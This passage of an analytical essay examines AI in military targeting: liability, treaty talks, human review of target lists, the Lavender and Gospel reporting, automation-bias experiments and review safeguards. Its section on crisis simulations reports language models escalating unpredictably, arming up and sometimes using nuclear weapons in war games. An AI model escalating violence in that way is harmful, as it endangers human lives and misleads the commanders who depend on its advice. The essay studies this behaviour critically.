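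Developers are in much the same position as the programmers in Sparrow's argument. A company that discloses how its model fails passes most of the responsibility to the customer, but it keeps that responsibility if it hides a known defect. American law is roughly similar. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, military contractors can defend themselves against many lawsuits over defective designs if they followed specifications the government approved and warned the government of any dangers that they knew about and it did not.

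Responsibility should also depend on how much control the developer keeps. The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A government that insists on this much control has little basis for blaming the developer when an officer misuses a model that works as described.

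### What governments and campaigners want

The United States holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and opposes a binding treaty. It prefers national rules, such as Directive 3000.09, and voluntary commitments. Congress could make some of those rules firmer. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel has approved measures on AI and autonomous weapons, but they would still need to become law.

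Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to decide what form that control takes, so its version of the principle would not restrict any state.

China's position sounds closer to the campaigners', but it defines "unacceptable" autonomous weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described them as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A drone with an off switch would not meet this definition. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons without giving up much that any army would want to build.

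Campaigners for a treaty want considerably more. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and for restrictions on the rest. The ICRC asks for nearly the same and wants the rules to be binding. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that, without a ban, criminals and armed groups could get autonomous weapons that target people more and more easily.

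Compliance with any treaty would be hard to verify. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator still has to approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If an army can remove that requirement by changing its software or its orders, an inspector who examines the drone may not be able to tell whether it needs approval to attack. Supporters of a treaty can reply that investigators could examine orders and data logs after an attack, and that a clear rule would affect what respectable armies buy and train for. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on governments handing over those logs.

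### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Before the review conference in November 2026, the convention's expert group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether they should be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed that the conference start negotiating one.

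Their proposal failed. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Reuters reporting carried in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

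Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch accused governments of putting off the problem. The experts now have a mandate to draft rules, but the countries that blocked a treaty mandate this year will still be able to block a treaty in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it in a separate process that doesn't need everyone's consent. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this. Governments used such a process to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, and they probably wouldn't join one on autonomous weapons either.

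The new mandate covers lethal autonomous weapon systems, not decision support. The drone with the broken link might count as one, depending on who chose its target, and so might the agent if its orders went straight to a weapon. The mandate would not cover the officer with 200 targets and two hours, because a person approves every strike, though the ordinary law of war still applies to her. Even if the experts produce a binding treaty by 2028, it may not affect the main way armed forces now use language models.

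## What human approval achieves in practice

An officer who has to approve every strike can prevent a mistake only if she notices it. That depends partly on how much time she has and partly on whether she can get information the software didn't have.

### Time and errors

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, about as many as US forces struck on the first day in Iran, and 50 teams each spend 12 hours reviewing them. That makes 600 hours of work, or 36 minutes per target. Ten teams would have about 7 minutes per target. The team numbers are invented because the real ones are not public.

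Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than on others. The ten teams could spend 3 minutes on each of 900 familiar bases and radar sites and still have 45 minutes for each of the other 100. But they would have to know which targets needed the longer review. The school in Minab was apparently on the list as part of a military base, so it would probably have been given 3 minutes.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. If reviewers catch half of those, 50 wrong targets pass. If they catch a fifth, 80 pass. In general:

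wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of proposals, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch. More time raises c only if reviewers can use it productively. At Minab, for example, repeated reviews never corrected the entry.

An army could measure e by having analysts who haven't seen the software's answer investigate a random sample of proposals from scratch. It could measure c by slipping known mistakes into the reviewers' queue, such as a clinic filed as a barracks, and counting how many they reject. It would also need to count the correct targets they reject, since a team that rejected everything would catch every error. And it would have to decide what "wrong" means, because analysts might disagree about whether a man who left an armed group two years ago is a correct target.

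These rates are hard to estimate from strikes, because often nobody investigates strikes that seem to have gone well. No military appears to have published either rate for a system in use. The best-known figures, a review of about 20 seconds and an error rate of about 10%, come from anonymous Israeli officers.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army used two AI systems to produce targets in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender marks people, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings. Neither is known to use a language model.

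The main account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. They said the army gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the system learned their shared characteristics. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. The sources did not list the characteristics, but a book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar machine and gives examples, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

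Officers set the rating at which someone became a target. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine also began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, where the army usually bombed him.

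About two weeks into the war, the army's intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, an error rate of 10%. The army then approved general use of the lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 targets, about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

That second number is suspiciously high. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Lavender was also used to identify members of Islamic Jihad, and one Israeli source put Hamas's strength at 40,000, so the figures are possible. But Lavender would have had to find most of the militants in Gaza with few mistakes, and filters that screen a whole population usually do much worse than that. The sample was also taken at one threshold, and the error rate probably rose when officers lowered it, because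 that added people whom Lavender had rated less likely to be militants.

The 20-second figure comes from B., who was describing his own work. He listened to check that the target was a man, because the army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Other sources also said that confirming that the target was male was the only check on the identity of alleged junior militants.

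B. said that he reviewed dozens of people a day. Ninety 20-second reviews would take only half an hour, so lack of time doesn't fully explain why the reviews were so short, though he may have had other duties. By his account, nobody required him to check anything else. He also said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice would reveal that a wife had the phone, but not that a brother did. So c was close to zero for the most common error, and listening for another ten minutes would hardly have raised it.

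Less is known about how the Gospel works. +972 Magazine spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, who said it processes more data than thousands of officers could and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. They did not explain how it scores a building. One former officer said a person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Another source, from the division that produces targets, said staff worked through a checklist and felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said publicly that the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 its AI-assisted system produced 100 in a day.

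Each file on a home also included an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. Under a general order such as "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any home where the estimate was five or fewer. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilians. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he says the New York Times later confirmed that officers could kill up to 20.

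The Israeli military denied to +972 Magazine that a kill list existed or that it uses AI to incriminate people. It called its systems "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", and said that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate under army directives and international law. It described Lavender as "simply a database" in a statement to the Guardian that The Conversation cited. The army has been more open about the Gospel, which it says produces targets quickly and improves the quality of intelligence.

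The claim that Lavender is only a database is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture, before the war, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that rates people by how similar they are to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, but added that people make the final decisions.

The speed of the reviews is less certain. Fortune (2024) and many other outlets repeated Abraham's report, so they are not independent sources. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that the account of reviews lasting seconds "was likely incorrect". They cite a Washington Post investigation and say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. But B. defended the system, so he had little reason to make the army look careless. The 20-second figure may well be accurate for one officer's work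 in the first weeks of the war but a poor guide to the whole army's. In both accounts, senior officers chose how much error to accept.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers can measure it directly, though in much calmer conditions than war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds, each lasting 7 or 10 seconds, with part of the aircraft hidden.

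In most rounds, a teammate then suggested an answer, and the participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its suggestion was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was about 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. So a little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow an AI's advice than none. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right and participants had got barely half of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve.

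In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could find the right answer without help.

| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
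| Practice answers that were right | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which they switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice results, knowledge of AI and views on it. Sensibly, the cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, and cared little whether it was a person or an algorithm.

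Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets also earned course credit and may have paid more attention. They had not yet served as officers, and a mistake in the test would not kill anyone.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds. That figure probably overstates how much they distrusted the AI. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which should give about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so their count seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change.

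Ignoring a machine's correct output can still be deadly. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In 2003, by contrast, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

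Reviewers would probably do worse in targeting than participants did in the experiment. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer reviewing a target list sees the software's proposal first and has to find a reason to reject it. She often can't check the proposal just by looking at a picture, either.

A more accurate machine can also make its reviewers less careful. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose better software cuts the number of wrong targets it proposes from 100 to 60, but reviewers, who now seldom find a mistake, catch a tenth of them instead of half. They would then approve 54 wrong targets instead of 50. A large enough improvement in the software can still outweigh the worse reviewing. If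 it proposed only 20 wrong targets, the same reviewers would approve 18.

Neither experiment used a language model. The adviser offered an identification, while Claude or ChatGPT can also write a paragraph in defence of a target and answer questions about it. This might help an officer find the flaw in a proposal, or it might lead her to dismiss a justified doubt. Very few public experiments test how serving officers or intelligence analysts use a language model's advice. Earlier studies found that US cadets trusted AI in theory but held conservative views on how the military should use and oversee it. These studies measured attitudes, and people who say they would check a machine's work may not do so at the end of a 12-hour shift.

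### Language models in crisis simulations

The advice is easier to test than the people who receive it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from a list of actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. They often built up their arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent.

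Later models have not clearly behaved better. In the 2026 war game at King's College London, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games.

Such numbers mean little without knowing how people would play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made that comparison by giving a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to language models that simulated such teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. Even telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

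These games are weak evidence about how a model would behave when used by a commander's staff. In the King's College and Rivera games, the models played national leaders, whereas armed forces mostly use them to summarise reports and compare options. The researchers wrote the lists of moves, and a model may treat the inclusion of a nuclear option as a sign that it is meant to be used. Small changes in the instructions can also change the outcome.

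But the games do show a problem that officers can't solve by approving one recommendation at a time. Suppose experienced staff would respond with force to 40 out of 100 border incidents, and a model recommends force in 55. Each of the 15 extra recommendations may look reasonable to the officer who receives it, especially if a different officer handles each incident. Only someone who compared many cases would notice that the model recommends force more often than experienced staff would. An army could test for this before relying on a model by giving the same past crises to staff with the model's advice and staff without it.

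### Whether AI can protect civilians

People also make terrible targeting decisions without AI. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. An exhausted or vengeful analyst may see a threat where there is none or forget to check a map. Software can compare every target with recent satellite images and a list of schools, without skipping any because of fatigue. Such a comparison might have identified the school in Minab.

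The former member of the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff who wrote for Just Security adds that militaries have vast data on their enemies but little on civilians. AI could help track where displaced people have gone and which aid groups are working nearby. It could also speed up investigations of civilian deaths after a strike, so that people planning later strikes can learn from them. The writer considers these tools technically feasible but offers no trial results.

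The Israeli military told reporters that its AI targeting system, the Gospel, had helped it find enemy fighters and equipment while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Critics called the system unproven at best. By then Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza. To support its claim, the military would have to publish how many civilians died in strikes that the Gospel proposed and in similar strikes that it didn't.

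Even a true claim that better intelligence reduces civilian deaths per strike could mislead, because it leaves out the number of strikes. Suppose the average falls from two deaths to one, but the faster work lets an army carry out 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000. Total civilian deaths then rise from 2,000 to 3,000. Supporters could reply that the extra strikes may end the war sooner, which is possible but hard to test.

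Orders can also matter more than accuracy. B. said that after the first week of the war the permitted number of civilian deaths for a junior militant fell from 15 to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", and that commanders then raised it again. Such orders can change the number of people at risk even if the software stays the same. AI could probably help a military that wanted to protect civilians do so more effectively, but the public evidence for this is mostly plausible proposals and unverified claims.

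### Making review work

Several remedies could strengthen a weak review, but they address different mistakes. B.'s example of a militant who gave his phone to his brother is a useful test of these remedies.

| Remedy | How it might save the brother | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An independent source | A drone or an informant reveals that another man has the phone | The second source turns out to rest on the same phone |
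| Required reasons | The officer has to write down why she thinks the user is the militant | She copies the software's reasons |
| Training | She knows that phones change hands in a war | Her orders don't require her to check |
| A slower tempo | She has time to look for other evidence | There is no other evidence in the file |
| Records for later audit | They don't save him, but they may reveal how common the mistake is | Nobody investigates the strikes |

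Checking the machine's answer against an independent source is the best-supported safeguard. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with a machine's answer and verify it independently. Adding reviewers does less, because a second officer who reads the same faulty file may miss everything the first one missed.

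Requiring officers to give reasons takes little effort, but the requirement is easy to evade, particularly when a language model can draft the reasons. According to the same review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. It would probably help more if the officer examined the evidence and recorded her own judgment before opening the software's recommendation, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. Because doing this for every target would use up much of the time the software saves, officers could do it for a random tenth, which would take far less time. Comparing the two judgments would show where officers and the software disagree.

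Governments find training the easiest remedy to endorse. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for it. The West Point results are encouraging, but the nine-country study is a reason for caution about short courses. If people with a little knowledge follow machines more readily than people with none, a brief introduction could make a reviewer worse.

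Training also can't correct a bad order. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, not automation bias. Lavender seems to be a case of this. Abraham's sources knew about its 10% error rate, and they said the army had told them to treat its output more or less as an order. Better-trained officers under the same order might have approved the same people.

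Delay does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, though surprise can be a reason to strike many such targets at once. It does much more harm when a launcher is about to move. A commander could therefore limit how many fixed targets each team may approve in a day and exempt urgent ones. This might have helped at Minab, where haste was reportedly part of the problem, but it would not have helped much with Lavender, where officers apparently had time to do more than they did.

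Without records, nobody can tell whether the other remedies work. A useful log would record what the software proposed, which evidence the officer opened, how long she took and what she decided. Such a log could quickly settle the dispute over the 20 seconds, if the Israeli army has one and lets outsiders read it.

An army can't tell from logs alone how many errors reviewers miss, so it would also have to plant some. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. The method is more dangerous with military targets. The software would have to stop every planted target from being sent to an aircraft, because otherwise an officer who failed the test would have ordered a real strike.
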